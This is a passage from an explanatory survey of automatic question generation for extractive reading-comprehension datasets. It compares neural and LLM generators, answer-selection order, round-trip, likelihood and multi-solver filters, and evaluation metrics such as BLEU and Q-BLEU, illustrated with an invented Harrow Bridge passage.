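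They scored the output with BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation that counts the runs of up to four words that a generated question shares with the human one, on a scale of 0 to 100. The network scored 12.28 and Heilman and Smith's system 11.18. Copying the longest clause of the sentence, which isn't a question, scored 11.20, so small differences in BLEU mean little. The result was clearer when four raters ranked questions for 100 sentences. With ties allowed, they ranked the network's question best 38.4% of the time, against 20.2% for the rule-based system and 66.4% for the human question.

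The network's questions were more natural than the rule-based ones, but they were no longer tied to the text. From a sentence saying that the rainforest survived the ice ages and allowed many species to evolve, it generated a question asking why the birds still grow during glacial periods. Du and colleagues suggest this question is harder because the reader must know that birds are a kind of species. But it seems unanswerable, since the sentence contains nothing about birds growing.

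A single sentence also sometimes contains too little information to generate a question from. For example, "It was designed by Anna Teller" doesn't identify "it". In a hand-labelled sample of 346 SQuAD pairs, about a fifth of the questions needed information from elsewhere in the paragraph. A version of the network that also encoded the paragraph did better on those questions but slightly worse overall, at 11.86.

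Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Question Generation from Text*, gave the network the answer as well as the sentence. They tagged each word as the beginning of the answer, inside it or outside it, so that in "It was designed by Anna Teller" the word "Anna" is the beginning, "Teller" is inside and everything else is outside. This makes the network the second half of an answer-first system, P(q | a, c). Its BLEU-4 score was 10.13 with the tags and 2.98 without them. The drop overstates how much worse the questions became, because each was compared with a human question about the tagged answer, and a sound question about another part of the sentence would score close to zero.

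Later systems mark the answer by placing a special symbol before and after it in the passage. Suppose the Harrow Bridge passage also mentioned that Anna Teller married in 1871. If a system received only the passage and the answer "1871", its input would not show whether the question should be about the bridge or the wedding. Symbols around one of the two dates would show which event to ask about. *Question Answering and Question Generation for Finnish* (2022) gives this ambiguity as the reason for marking the answer.

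*Generative Language Models for Paragraph-Level Question Generation* (Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados, 2022) combined this marking with T5 and BART, language models already trained on large amounts of general text. The largest T5 scored 27.21 on the test questions on which Du's network scored 12.28, and even the smallest scored 24.40. These results depend on a large training set of human-written questions. A multilingual version of T5 scored 23.03 in English but 0.87 in German, where it had only 9,314 training questions. Ushio and colleagues think the small training set explains part of the gap. They also warn that BLEU may be a poor guide to answerability, because it usually doesn't take the answer into account.

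### Choosing the answer, and whether the order matters

In these experiments, people had already chosen the answers. A system that starts with only a passage must choose its own, and this proved difficult. *Two-Stage Synthesis Networks for Transfer Learning in Machine Comprehension* (2017) describes a network that labels each word as part of an answer or not, and treats every unbroken run of answer words as a candidate answer.

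Another approach is to predict where the answer starts and where it ends. Without a question, a passage has many good answers, so predicting the two separately can combine the start of one answer with the end of another. On the Harrow Bridge passage, a start at "1871" and an end at "Teller" would give "1871. It was designed by Anna Teller". *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (2019) therefore scores each start and end as a pair. Systems also need to look beyond names and dates. *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) reports that named entities make up only about half of SQuAD's answers, and that answer selection was the system's bottleneck.

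Shakeri and colleagues compared the orders. They trained each generator on SQuAD, used it to generate ten question-answer pairs for each of up to 100,000 passages from a new source, and kept the five to which the generator assigned the highest probability. They then trained a question-answering system on the generated pairs alone and tested it on human-written questions from a similar source. The table gives its F1 scores. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and DuoRC contains questions about film plots.

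| Training data | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ | DuoRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only, no generated questions | 58.9 | 56.4 | 56.1 | 34.9 |
| Answer first, in one text | 61.3 | 55.4 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| Question first, in one text | 63.4 | 57.9 | 52.0 | 35.3 |
| Question first, answer in a second pass | 65.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |

The two-pass system writes the question, joins it to the passage, and processes both again to produce the answer. It did best on all four sets. Shakeri and colleagues suggest that answers chosen without a question tend to include stray words or leave out needed ones. But part of the system's lead came from the selection step. When the researchers kept all ten pairs, it scored 62.6 on Natural Questions, below the 64.0 of the one-text, question-first system.

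Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, later found that the best order for generating questions and answers depends on the underlying model. They tested two answer-first designs, one with a separate model for each step and one with a shared model. A third design wrote a list of questions and answers as a single text, with each question before its answer. They too trained a question-answering system on each generator's output, and averaged its F1 over four kinds of text. With the largest T5, the third design did best, at 53.7, against 52.0 and 49.5 for the answer-first designs. With the largest BART, the shared answer-first model scored 54.3 and the third design only 17.5, possibly because T5, unlike BART, had already been trained on structured text.

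The best generators appear to match the 53.3 that came from training on human-written questions, but they did so by producing far more questions, about twice as many for the single-text T5 design and nearly four times as many for the answer-first designs. When Ushio and colleagues cut the generated sets to the size of the human set, none did better than the human set.

### What large language models ask by default

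A large language model can write questions from a plain-language instruction, without any training on SQuAD. Developers now build whole test sets this way, with tools such as YourBench. But without further instructions, the models tend to write questions that do not suit span answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, gave four models the same 256 Wikipedia passages and asked each for four self-contained questions per passage. They compared the results with two human-written sets: TriviaQA, compiled by quiz enthusiasts, and HotpotQA, in which crowdworkers wrote questions that combine information from several paragraphs. An LLM judge sorted the questions into ten types, including "descriptive" questions, which need an explanation of how or why something is as it is.

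The researchers measured how long an answer each question needs by having a model answer it, then asking for shorter and shorter versions and keeping the shortest that the judge rated as highly as the original. For the human sets, they counted the words in the gold answers.

| Who wrote the questions | Descriptive questions | Average answer length in words |
|---|---|---|
| People (TriviaQA) | 3.0% | 2.0 |
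| People (HotpotQA) | 1.5% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 27.1% | 7.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.4% | 7.5 |
| GPT-4o | 37.1% | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44.7% | 13.7 |

On the Harrow Bridge passage, a typical descriptive question would be "How did the Harrow Bridge come to replace the earlier one?" A good answer mentions the flood, the old bridge and the new one, and no single span of the passage covers all three. Zhang and colleagues did not check how many answers were spans, but longer answers are less likely to be spans, and when they are, readers disagree more about where they start and end. Two other wordings of the prompt produced nearly the same mix of question types.

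The table probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. TriviaQA and HotpotQA were made for short answers, so they don't show what people would ask if they could ask anything. The judge's scale also gave top marks only to answers that were "fully accurate and detailed", and a correct answer that lacked depth got three out of five. A one-word answer could therefore lose marks for being short, which would make the questions seem to need longer answers than they do. Despite these problems, the practical conclusion is still that a prompt for span questions has to ask for them explicitly.

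### Putting the criteria into the prompt

*On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) includes an example of a prompt for generating questions. The prompt presents the passage as a numbered list of sentences and instructs the model to return each question with its answer and the numbers of the supporting sentences, in a fixed format that a program can read. The sentence numbers make it easy to check where an answer comes from.

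Other parts of the prompt would harm a span dataset. The prompt requires some questions that need implicit reasoning, whose answers may not appear in the text, and it requires later questions to refer back to earlier ones with pronouns. "When did it open?" makes sense after a question about the Harrow Bridge but not by itself. A prompt for span questions would need instructions to copy the answer word for word from the passage, use the shortest phrase that answers the question, name the thing asked about, and write nothing if the passage supports no good question. It would also have to specify the order of the output, since listing the answer before the question makes the model choose the answer first.

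Models follow instructions less reliably as the text and the number of questions grow. In *Savaal*, Noorbakhsh, Chandler and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o whole research papers and dissertations and instructed it not to repeat questions. It followed this instruction when asked for a few questions, but batches of 20 often contained duplicates. Working one paragraph at a time, as SQuAD's annotators did, avoids most of this problem, though questions written from a small part of a document can focus on minor details.

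Stricter instructions help keep questions answerable from the text. Damastuti (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Supervised LLM Question Generation from Educational Textbooks*, generated 566 questions from Indonesian primary-school textbooks with two older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using strict, medium and loose prompts. The textbook contained the answer to 97.9% of the questions from strict prompts and 72.8% of those from loose ones. The choice of model mattered much less, as the share was 87.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 84.1% for Gemini.

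### Checking that the answer is in the passage

Even with a strict prompt, about one answer in fifty was missing from the book. A program can catch these cases by searching the passage for the exact answer. If the model answers "two estates nearby" but the passage has "two nearby estates", the search fails, and the developer can drop the question or ask the model to quote again. The search should match whole words, or it will find the answer "oak" inside "soaked".

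In the textbook study, Damastuti used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good decisions, to train a supervisor to accept or reject questions. The answers to all the questions it accepted were in the book, but a simple rule that checked whether the answer was there performed similarly. This is unsurprising, because every question such a rule accepts has its answer in the book.

When the answer occurs more than once, a search alone can't identify which occurrence the question is about. If the passage also says that Anna Teller married in 1871, the answer "1871" to "When did the Harrow Bridge open?" appears in two places. This doesn't affect scoring by exact match or F1, which compare words rather than positions, but it can affect training. Many extractive systems learn to predict where the answer starts and ends, so storing the wrong occurrence would train such a system to select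 the wedding date. One solution is to have the model quote the supporting sentence or give its number, then search for the answer only in that sentence. If the answer still occurs twice, the safest course is to drop the question or mark the position by hand.

The search enforces only the span rule, so it accepts the unanswerable question about the wooden bridge's designer with the answer "Anna Teller" and the ambiguous question about the building date with "1790". It also accepts any wrong gold answer whose words occur in the passage. Catching these faults requires a check on meaning, such as human review or the round-trip filter, which keeps a question only if a second model returns the same answer.

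### Controlling difficulty as well

Teachers and test makers often want questions of a particular difficulty, which adds another demand on the generator. Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, describe an answer-first system from their earlier work that does this for span questions. One model picks a span to suit the requested difficulty, and another writes the question. They define difficulty with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing in which a learner of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

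P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A learner whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is a point higher has about a 73% chance. To estimate the difficulty, b, of each training question, the researchers had question-answering systems of varying strength answer the questions in place of students. Their 2025 system uses Llama 3.1 to write multiple-choice questions instead, and still writes the correct answer before the question.

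A single prompt often fails to meet several requirements at once. In *A Multi-Agent Framework for Feature-Constrained Difficulty Control in Reading Comprehension Item Generation*, Hwang, Seo and colleagues (2026) set targets for six features, including vocabulary, sentence length and the reasoning required. From 40 source texts, they generated passages at eight difficulty levels, each with a multiple-choice question. When GPT-5 received all the targets in one prompt, only 2.5% of its items met every target, although it met 77.8% of the targets on average.

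The paper's own system, built on the much smaller Qwen3-32B, met every target in 92.3% of items. It writes several drafts, and separate programs and LLM judges measure each one against the targets. One copy of the model then plans a correction and others carry it out, and this repeats until a draft passes or the system reaches a limit. The comparison favours this system because it can keep revising until a draft passes its own checks, while GPT-5 got one attempt. Extra attempts helped GPT-5, but most of the gain came in the first five.

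Repeated revision can take a lot of computation, with up to 100 rounds and more than 130,000 words or word pieces of output for the answer options alone. The system also writes its own passages for its multiple-choice items, whereas a span-question generator usually has to work with a fixed text. Three experts compared pairs of items from neighbouring levels and agreed that the intended harder item was harder in 76% of pairs, against 57% for GPT-5 with a single prompt. Hwang and colleagues did not test the items on students, so we don't know whether students would find the higher levels harder.

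## Automatic filters for answerability and uniqueness

An exact search can't detect unanswerable or ambiguous questions, and people can't read millions of generated ones. Developers therefore have a second model try to answer each question and use its answers to decide which questions to keep.

### The round-trip filter

In *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency*, Chris Alberti and colleagues at Google introduced the filter that many later systems adapted. The name describes the route from an answer to a question and back to an answer. It takes three models, each of which the researchers made by training BERT, a general language model from Google, on questions written by people:

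- an answer-extraction model, P(a | c), which picks a span of the passage to ask about
- a question-generation model, P(q | a, c), which writes a question for that span
- a question-answering model, P(a | q, c), which answers the question from the passage

The procedure for each passage has four steps:

1. The first model ranks the spans, and a program draws one of the top ten at random. On the Harrow Bridge passage, this might be "1871".
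2. The second model receives the passage and "1871", and writes "When was the bridge built?"
3. The third model receives the passage and the question, but not the intended answer, and returns the span it gives the highest probability. Suppose this is "1790".
4. The program compares the two answers. They differ, so it drops the question. If they had matched, it would have kept the question with "1871" as the gold answer.

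The filter works correctly here because the question is ambiguous. The next table shows how it would treat five other question-answer pairs, assuming plausible replies from the third model.

| Question | Intended answer | Third model's answer | Filter | Is the question sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the Harrow Bridge? | Anna Teller | Anna Teller | keeps it | yes |
| When was the bridge built? | 1790 | 1790 | keeps it | no, not unique |
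| Who designed the wooden bridge? | Anna Teller | Anna Teller | keeps it | no, not answerable |
| Who designed the crossing that replaced the 1790 bridge? | Anna Teller | flood | drops it | yes |
| What destroyed the wooden bridge? | flood | flood | keeps it | yes, but guessable |

The ambiguous question about the building date passes the filter if the first step happens to pick "1790". The filter detects an ambiguity only when the two models give different answers, and models trained on the same human questions tend to give the same one. Trischler's team found that a model can learn which span SQuAD's workers highlight when a question is unclear. If the answer-extraction and question-answering models have both learned this, they will give the same answer to questions that a fresh reader would find ambiguous.

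The question about the wooden bridge's designer passes the filter for a similar reason. Alberti's question-answering model was trained only on questions that have answers, and the program always took the model's highest-scoring span, so the model could not mark a question as unanswerable. The filter could drop this question only if the model returned a different wrong span.

The fourth question is sound but needs an extra step of reasoning, and the third model gets it wrong. The filter cannot distinguish a bad question from a good one that is too hard for the model, so it drops both. The flood question passes because the third model is always given the passage. A correct answer therefore shows that the passage is enough to answer the question, but not that it is necessary.

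### How many good questions the filter loses

Alberti and colleagues took 8 million passages from Wikipedia and generated one question from each, using three models trained on SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions. About 2.4 million questions, or 30%, passed the filter. Three other models, trained on Natural Questions, wrote another question for each passage, and 3.2 million of those passed.

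The researchers then checked 90 questions by hand. Of the 46 that had passed the filter, 39% were correct, compared with 16% of the 44 that had failed. So the filter favours correct questions, but about three in five of the questions it kept were faulty.

By a rough calculation from these figures, the filter kept about half of the correct questions. If 39% of the 2.4 million kept questions and 16% of the 5.6 million discarded questions were correct, the filter kept about 0.94 million correct questions and discarded about 0.90 million. The samples are so small that the true share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Alberti and colleagues also don't say which trio of models wrote the 90 questions. The same calculation with the Natural Questions figures gives 62%.

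Despite the faulty questions, the generated data helped in training. A large BERT model trained only on SQuAD 2.0 scored an exact match of 78.7 on the development questions. Training it first on 3 million generated items and then on SQuAD 2.0 raised the score to 80.1, and adding the items from the Natural Questions models raised it to 81.2. The researchers made about 600,000 of the first 3 million items unanswerable on purpose by pairing a question with a different part of the same Wikipedia page, so the filtered questions may not account for all of the gain. Runs without the filter scored lower, which is better evidence that the filter itself helped.

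### Two questions for each answer

One way to lose fewer good questions is to generate two for each answer. Puri, Spring and colleagues did this in *Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data*, using different random sampling methods, and ran each question through the round-trip filter separately. If both passed, they kept both.

To isolate the filter's effect, they had a model write questions for answers that SQuAD's crowdworkers had chosen. They then trained two question-answering systems on those questions, one built on their own version of BERT and the other on Google's public version. The table gives the systems' exact-match scores on SQuAD's development questions.

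| Training questions | Number | Their own BERT | Public BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, no filter | 42,472 | 83.4 | 79.0 |
| Generated, one per answer, filtered | 24,310 | 84.0 | 76.5 |
| Generated, two per answer, filtered | 47,772 | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Written by people | 42,472 | 86.3 | 82.4 |

The plain filter removed 43% of the questions. This helped one system slightly but lowered the other's score by 2.5 points, which Puri and colleagues attribute to the public model's greater need for data. With two questions per answer, both systems gained.

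Filtering helped far more when a model chose the answers as well as writing the questions. The study's own BERT model scored 79.1 when trained on all 229,297 unfiltered questions and 86.3 when trained on the 93,866 that passed the filter, the same score as with human-written questions. Generating two questions per answer raised the score to 87.1. Machine-chosen answers include spans that start or end in the wrong place, and the filter tends to remove these because a question-answering model is unlikely to return the same faulty span.

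A stronger filter model should lose fewer hard questions because it can answer more of them, but the results only partly support this. The largest filter model, with 1.2 billion parameters, kept the most questions and gave the best training results. But the public BERT kept more questions than the team's own mid-sized model (177,712 against 144,322), and the system trained on BERT's questions was slightly worse.

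### Filtering by likelihood

The round-trip filter is also slow, since a separate model has to answer every generated question. Shakeri and colleagues avoided this by reusing a number that the generator produces anyway, the probability it assigns to its own output. As the last section described, they generated ten pairs per passage and kept the top five. For their question-first systems, the score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the words in the answer, given the passage and the question:

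score = log p(a₁ | q, c) + log p(a₂ | a₁, q, c) + ...

If the generator gives "flood" a probability of 0.8, the score is log 0.8 = −0.22. If it gives each word of "the Lune quarry" a probability of 0.8, the score is 3 log 0.8 = −0.67. Longer answers therefore score lower even when the probability of each word is the same. Shakeri and colleagues also tried averaging over the words, which removes this penalty but worked slightly less well.

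They compared the two filters on questions from their best generator, the two-pass system. Training on the generated questions alone gave these F1 scores:

| Filter | Natural Questions | NewsQA | BioASQ | DuoRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 65.6 | 60.0 | 57.8 | 35.8 |
| Round trip | 66.5 | 60.8 | 57.0 | 35.3 |

Neither filter is better overall, and their results never differ by a full point. Likelihood filtering can therefore replace the other filter, and it needs less compute. But it can score a confident wrong answer highly, so the question about the wooden bridge's designer could reach the top five with the answer "Anna Teller". Because it ranks questions within each passage, it also keeps five out of ten even when all ten are bad. The score is noisy too. It rises with the F1 between the generator's answer and a second model's answer, but Shakeri and colleagues found that a threshold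 high enough to keep only perfect matches would discard the vast majority of the questions. On BioASQ, the two-pass system's questions trained a slightly better model without filtering.

### Filtering against a whole corpus

These filters give the answering model the source passage. Lewis, Wu and colleagues (2021) call this local filtering in *PAQ* and point out that it lets through questions that are clear only alongside their passage. For example, only someone reading about the Harrow Bridge could answer "Who designed the bridge?" The paper's global filter gives the model only the question, and the model must search all of Wikipedia, read 50 retrieved passages and produce the intended answer.

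PAQ stands for "Probably Asked Questions", a store of question-answer pairs the team generated from 10 million Wikipedia passages. Of 279 million generated questions, 65 million (23%) passed the global filter. The team also built a system that answers a new question by finding similar questions in the store and returning the best match's answer, so wrong answers in the store directly reduce its accuracy. The table gives the system's exact match on Natural Questions when the store contains one version of the generated questions.

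| Filter | Questions in the store | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0 million | 30.6 |
| Local | 31.7 million | 34.9 |
| Global | 14.1 million | 44.3 |

The global filter produced the best system from the smallest store. Lewis and colleagues read 50 of the questions in PAQ and found that 82% matched the passage and contained enough detail to find the answer, well above the 39% in Alberti's check, though the two teams may have used different standards. One of the failures asks how many jerseys the basketball player Mitch Richmond has and gives the answer "2", which was his jersey number. Some ambiguous questions also passed the filter, including one that asks which country the village of Pinewood is in and gives the answer "England", though the United States also has a Pinewood.

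This filter also loses hard questions, because a valid question that the filter model gets wrong never enters the store. The model answered only 46.1% of Natural Questions test items correctly and 53.1% of TriviaQA's, and Lewis and colleagues expected this to limit their system. Yet on Natural Questions the system scored 1.6 points above the filter model. They suggest that generated questions may be easier to answer because they are worded more clearly than human ones.

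For reading comprehension, a global filter is too strict because it removes questions that are clear to readers who have the passage. It would remove every question about the Harrow Bridge, which is invented and has no Wikipedia article. The filter is also too lenient, because the questions it keeps can be answered without the passage. A model that has memorized enough of Wikipedia could answer many of them with no text at all.

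### Language models as their own filter

A single large language model can both generate question-answer pairs and filter them. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Samuel, Aynaou and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write new passages in the style of three small datasets, write a question and answer for each, and then answer its own question without seeing the first answer. They kept a pair if the two answers matched, and trained a smaller model on the original data plus the new pairs.

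The filter helped in one of four comparisons. On CovidQA, a set of questions about the pandemic, exact match was 25.8 with the original data alone. With one example question in the prompt, it rose to 30.8 with GPT-4's questions and 31.9 with the filtered ones. With two examples, filtering lowered the score from 31.2 to 30.8. On PolicyQA, which covers privacy policies, filtering lowered it from 32.2 to 30.8 with one example and from 31.0 to 30.5 with two. Samuel and colleagues think the unfiltered questions were more varied, which helped more than precision did. The differences are small enough that chance could explain them. The third dataset is too small to show whether filtering helps, because its test set has nine questions and one more correct answer adds 11 points.

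A model that checks its own work is likely to repeat its own mistakes. If GPT-4 misreads a passage while writing a question, it may misread it the same way while answering. *S3-R1* (Goel, Udathu and colleagues, 2026) has the same weakness, although its check is stricter. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote questions that draw on several documents, then answered each one twice, first from the source documents and then from the top 40 documents returned by a keyword search. A question was kept if the F1 between the two answers reached a set threshold. Requiring an exact match would have dropped too many sound questions, such as one answered with "Lune" the first time and "the Lune quarry" the second. A model trained partly on the verified questions did better than one trained partly on unverified ones, so the check seems to remove some harmful questions even though Gemini both wrote and checked them.

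A reviewer model can also judge a question without answering it. Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, generated 31,777 questions from German statutes. A reviewer model, which saw only the statute, checked whether the text answered each question, whether it fully supported the given answer, and whether the question-answer pair repeated another one. It kept 23,905, or 75%. Most of the rejected questions were easy, and repeated paraphrases were common among the easy questions. The reviewer kept all 441 of the hardest questions, which combine several sections of law. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that the review does not suppress these rarer questions, but the reviewer might also have passed complicated questions because it couldn't follow them. Models trained on this data beat those trained on a simpler unfiltered set, but the questions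 in the two sets were also written differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the review.

### Several solvers and rival answers

A single solver's answer can show that a question is answerable, but detecting a second possible answer requires several solvers. Most of the 2026 pipelines that use several solvers generate questions for systems that search many documents, and the answers to these questions need not be spans. The same checks would work equally well on a single passage.

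*SciLENS* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) draws four models at random from a pool of 20 for each question. Each model searches for evidence and judges separately whether the answer is correct and whether it is the only one. The filter keeps a question only if all four judge its answer both correct and unique.

How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. If each verifier wrongly accepts 30% of ambiguous questions and their mistakes are independent, all four will accept only 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, of them. If they all make the same mistakes, they will accept 30%, the same as a single verifier. Drawing from 20 models should make the mistakes more independent, though models trained on much the same text will share some errors. Requiring unanimity also discards sound questions. If each verifier wrongly rejects 10% of them, independently of the others, only 0.9⁴, or 66%,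 will pass.

Another filter, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), runs a solver on each question several times and collects rival answers, meaning any answers other than the gold answer that come up more than once. A model then compares the rival with the gold answer. If it prefers the rival, the gold answer is probably wrong. If neither fits the question, the question is contradictory, and if both fit, it is underspecified. The filter drops the question in all three cases. For "When was the bridge built?", with "1871" as the gold answer, repeated runs would probably also return "1790". Since both dates fit, the filter would drop the question. A round trip would drop it only if its single reply happened to be "1790".

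*REDSearcher* (2026) combines a similar uniqueness check with a more lenient test of answerability. A strong model with search tools attempts each question several times, and the question is kept if at least one attempt produces the gold answer. Repeated attempts keep more of the hard questions. If the model solves a sound question 40% of the time, a single attempt loses it 60% of the time, while four attempts lose it only 0.6⁴, or 13%, of the time. But repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong reply will match a wrong gold answer. The uniqueness check partly offsets this by discarding questions for which the attempts produced a plausible alternative answer. *REDSearcher* describes the check as "not a formal guarantee of uniqueness". Annotators examined 500 of the finished questions for consistency and sufficient evidence, and more than 85% passed.

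It also makes sense to run checks that need little compute before those that need more. *DR Pixel* (2026), a benchmark of questions about research papers, lists the share of drafted questions that remain after each filter. A rule that every question must have exactly one answer cut the share from 97% to 86%. A later test, in which a solver tried to answer each question from the correct evidence, cut it from 24.8% to 22.1%. A solver check could remove many more questions from a raw set, since earlier filters had already removed most of the drafts here.

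### Questions solved without the source

None of these checks on answers can detect whether a question needs its source. Testing that requires a solver without the source, and several 2026 pipelines include one. *REDSearcher* discards any question that a model answers correctly without tools, and the Beam filter does the same because the model may have memorised the answer. On the Harrow Bridge passage, such a check could catch the flood question, which the round-trip filter would pass.

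*RECON* (2026), a test of how well models use information from long case files, had GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt each of its 1,604 questions without the file, with instructions to decline if unsure. The filter removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. This rule avoids removing a question because of one lucky guess, but it also keeps any question that only one of the three models knows. After filtering, the three models' scores without the file are low by construction, so they no longer show how guessable the remaining questions are for other models.

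The choice of solver also matters because people and models know different things. *OenoBench* (2026), a set of questions about wine, limited the share of questions that a model could answer without the source fact. It raised the limit from 25% to 50% after a comparison with people's verdicts showed that the models classed too many questions as answerable without the source. It kept the flagged questions as a separate group so that scores could be reported with and without them. The check skipped the questions meant for experts on the assumption, which the check did not test, that nobody could answer them without the source.

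### Keeping only what a model fails

To get hard questions, some developers keep only those that a model gets wrong. This can raise the share of questions with wrong gold answers, because a model will almost always be marked wrong on them.

Schimanski, Kolli and colleagues (2026), in *pdfQA*, generated 7,655 questions about long documents with GPT-4.1. A smaller model checked that each question made sense without its source paragraph. It also checked the answer twice, once against the source paragraphs and again with five similar paragraphs added, in case these contradicted it. These checks removed 1,565 questions. The researchers then gave GPT-4o mini the whole document and dropped the 4,108 questions it answered fully, which left 1,982. Two annotators read 200 of these and judged 88% entirely correct.

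That result implies that around 238 of the final questions are faulty. If GPT-4o mini failed every faulty question, those 238 were also the only faulty ones among the 6,090 that reached the difficulty filter, or about 4% of them. By this rough calculation, keeping only the questions the model failed tripled the share of faulty questions, from 4% to 12%.

The same filters removed 58% of 22,866 human-written questions from nine existing datasets, mostly because the questions referred to something like "the table" without identifying it. Schimanski and colleagues do not conclude that those datasets are bad, since many of the questions were written for a single table or paragraph and the filters tested whether each made sense for a whole document.

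Adding a second, stronger solver helps filter out questions with wrong gold answers. *Autodata* (2026) accepts a question only if a weak model gets it right at most once in four attempts and a strong model at least three times. A question with a wrong gold answer would rarely pass, since the strong model would have to give the same wrong answer at least three times. The Beam filter instead keeps a question if the strong model's success rate is at least 12.5 percentage points higher than the weak model's, or if the weak model never succeeds. Its makers observe that when a weak model beats a strong one, the gold answer is often plausible but wrong. However, the second condition would still keep a question with a wrong gold answer if neither model ever gave that answer.

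### What a training gain shows about the questions

Most of the evidence for the older filters is that systems score higher after training on filtered questions. When two sets of the same size come from the same generator and one trains a better system, that set probably has fewer faulty questions, or its faulty questions do less harm. Alberti and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered sets at several sizes, and systems trained on the filtered questions consistently scored higher.

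The gain in exact match is much weaker evidence that any particular question is sound. In Alberti's hand check, most of the questions that passed the filter were faulty, yet training on them still raised exact match. A system can learn from a faulty "when" question that the answer should be a date. Alberti's system also trained on SQuAD's human-written questions afterwards, which could have corrected some of what it had learned from the faulty ones.

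Training scores also depend on both the quality and the number of questions. In Puri and colleagues' test with human-chosen answers, the filter made the public BERT worse, although it had probably removed more bad questions than good ones. In their largest experiment, a system trained on nearly 20 million generated questions reached an exact match of 88.4 on SQuAD, compared with 87.7 for one trained on the 87,599 human questions. The first system had over 200 times as many questions, so its higher score doesn't show that the generated questions were individually as good as the human ones.

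The passages don't have to be true either. The team repeated the experiment with 17.4 million questions about articles that a language model had written in the style of Wikipedia, and exact match was again 88.4. Extracting an answer takes the same skill whether or not the text is accurate, so a gain from training on the questions is not evidence that the source is accurate.

Finally, if a test allows the same shortcuts as the training questions, a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to use them. As described earlier, matching words is usually enough to find the right sentence in SQuAD, so generated questions that reuse the passage's words would raise a system's SQuAD score by teaching it to match words. Guessable questions can also raise the score, by teaching the system which answers are likely.

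## How people and metrics rate generated questions

Training gains can't show which generated questions are sound, so researchers also score the questions one at a time, using formulas, human raters or LLM judges.

### Matching a human-written question

The most popular formula is BLEU, which compares a generated question with a reference, meaning a question that a person wrote for the same passage and answer. The calculation has three steps:

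1. For each length n from 1 to 4, find pₙ, the share of the generated question's n-word runs that also occur in the reference.
2. Take the geometric mean of the four shares, (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).
3. If the generated question has c words and the reference has more, r, multiply by a penalty for brevity, e^(1 − r/c).

Suppose the reference is "Where did the stone for the Harrow Bridge come from?" and a generator leaves out "stone", producing "Where did the for the Harrow Bridge come from?" All nine of its words occur in the reference, as do 7 of its 8 two-word sequences, 5 of its 7 three-word sequences and 3 of its 6 four-word sequences. The geometric mean of these four proportions is 0.748 and the brevity penalty is 0.895, so BLEU-4 is 0.669, or 66.9 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. But the passage gives one source for the stone and another for the oak, so without "stone" a reader can't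 tell which the question is about.

Sound questions can score much lower. "Where did the stone come from?" scores 31.0, and "Which quarry supplied the stone?" scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

Related measures accept looser matches. ROUGE-L allows gaps between matching words, METEOR accepts synonyms, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings. All of them still measure closeness to a reference, although one passage and answer can allow many good questions. In *QAScore*, Ji, Lyu and colleagues (2022) give the example of a passage about Ireland, where "What is the capital of Ireland?" and a question about the largest city in Leinster have the same answer, Dublin, but almost no words in common. Collecting more references would help, but they could not cover every good question.

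### Giving more weight to the words that matter

*Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems* (Nema and Khapra, 2018) tries to improve BLEU by adding an answerability score. The score sorts the words of a question into four types: names, other content words, question words such as "where", and function words such as "the". For each type i, mᵢ is the number of words that match the reference question, gᵢ is the number in the generated question, and rᵢ is the number in the reference question. Each type has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1.

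- precision P = the sum of wᵢ × mᵢ/gᵢ over the four types
- recall R = the sum of wᵢ × mᵢ/rᵢ
- answerability A = 2PR ÷ (P + R)
- Q-BLEU = δ × A + (1 − δ) × BLEU

The weights come from human ratings. For SQuAD with single-word BLEU, they are 0.41 for names, 0.36 for content words, 0.20 for question words and 0.03 for function words, and δ is 0.66.

In the damaged question about the stone, every word matches, so P is 1. The reference has two content words, "stone" and "come", and only "come" remains. R is therefore 0.41 + 0.36 × ½ + 0.20 + 0.03 = 0.82, and A is 0.90. The table gives the scores of all three questions on a scale of 0 to 100. A type absent from the generated question counts as zero.

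| Generated question | Sound? | BLEU-4 | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the for the Harrow Bridge come from? | no | 66.9 | 90 |
| Where did the stone come from? | yes | 31.0 | 58 |
| Which quarry supplied the stone? | yes | 0 | 17 |

The new score ranks the three questions in the same wrong order. Names matter most on average, so leaving out "Harrow Bridge" lowers the score more than leaving out "stone". In this passage "stone" determines the answer, but the formula doesn't use the passage. The published examples include similar failures. When Nema and Khapra removed "Tesla" from a question about when the inventor began working for a company, raters gave the shortened question 0.10 out of 1 and Q-BLEU gave it 0.84.

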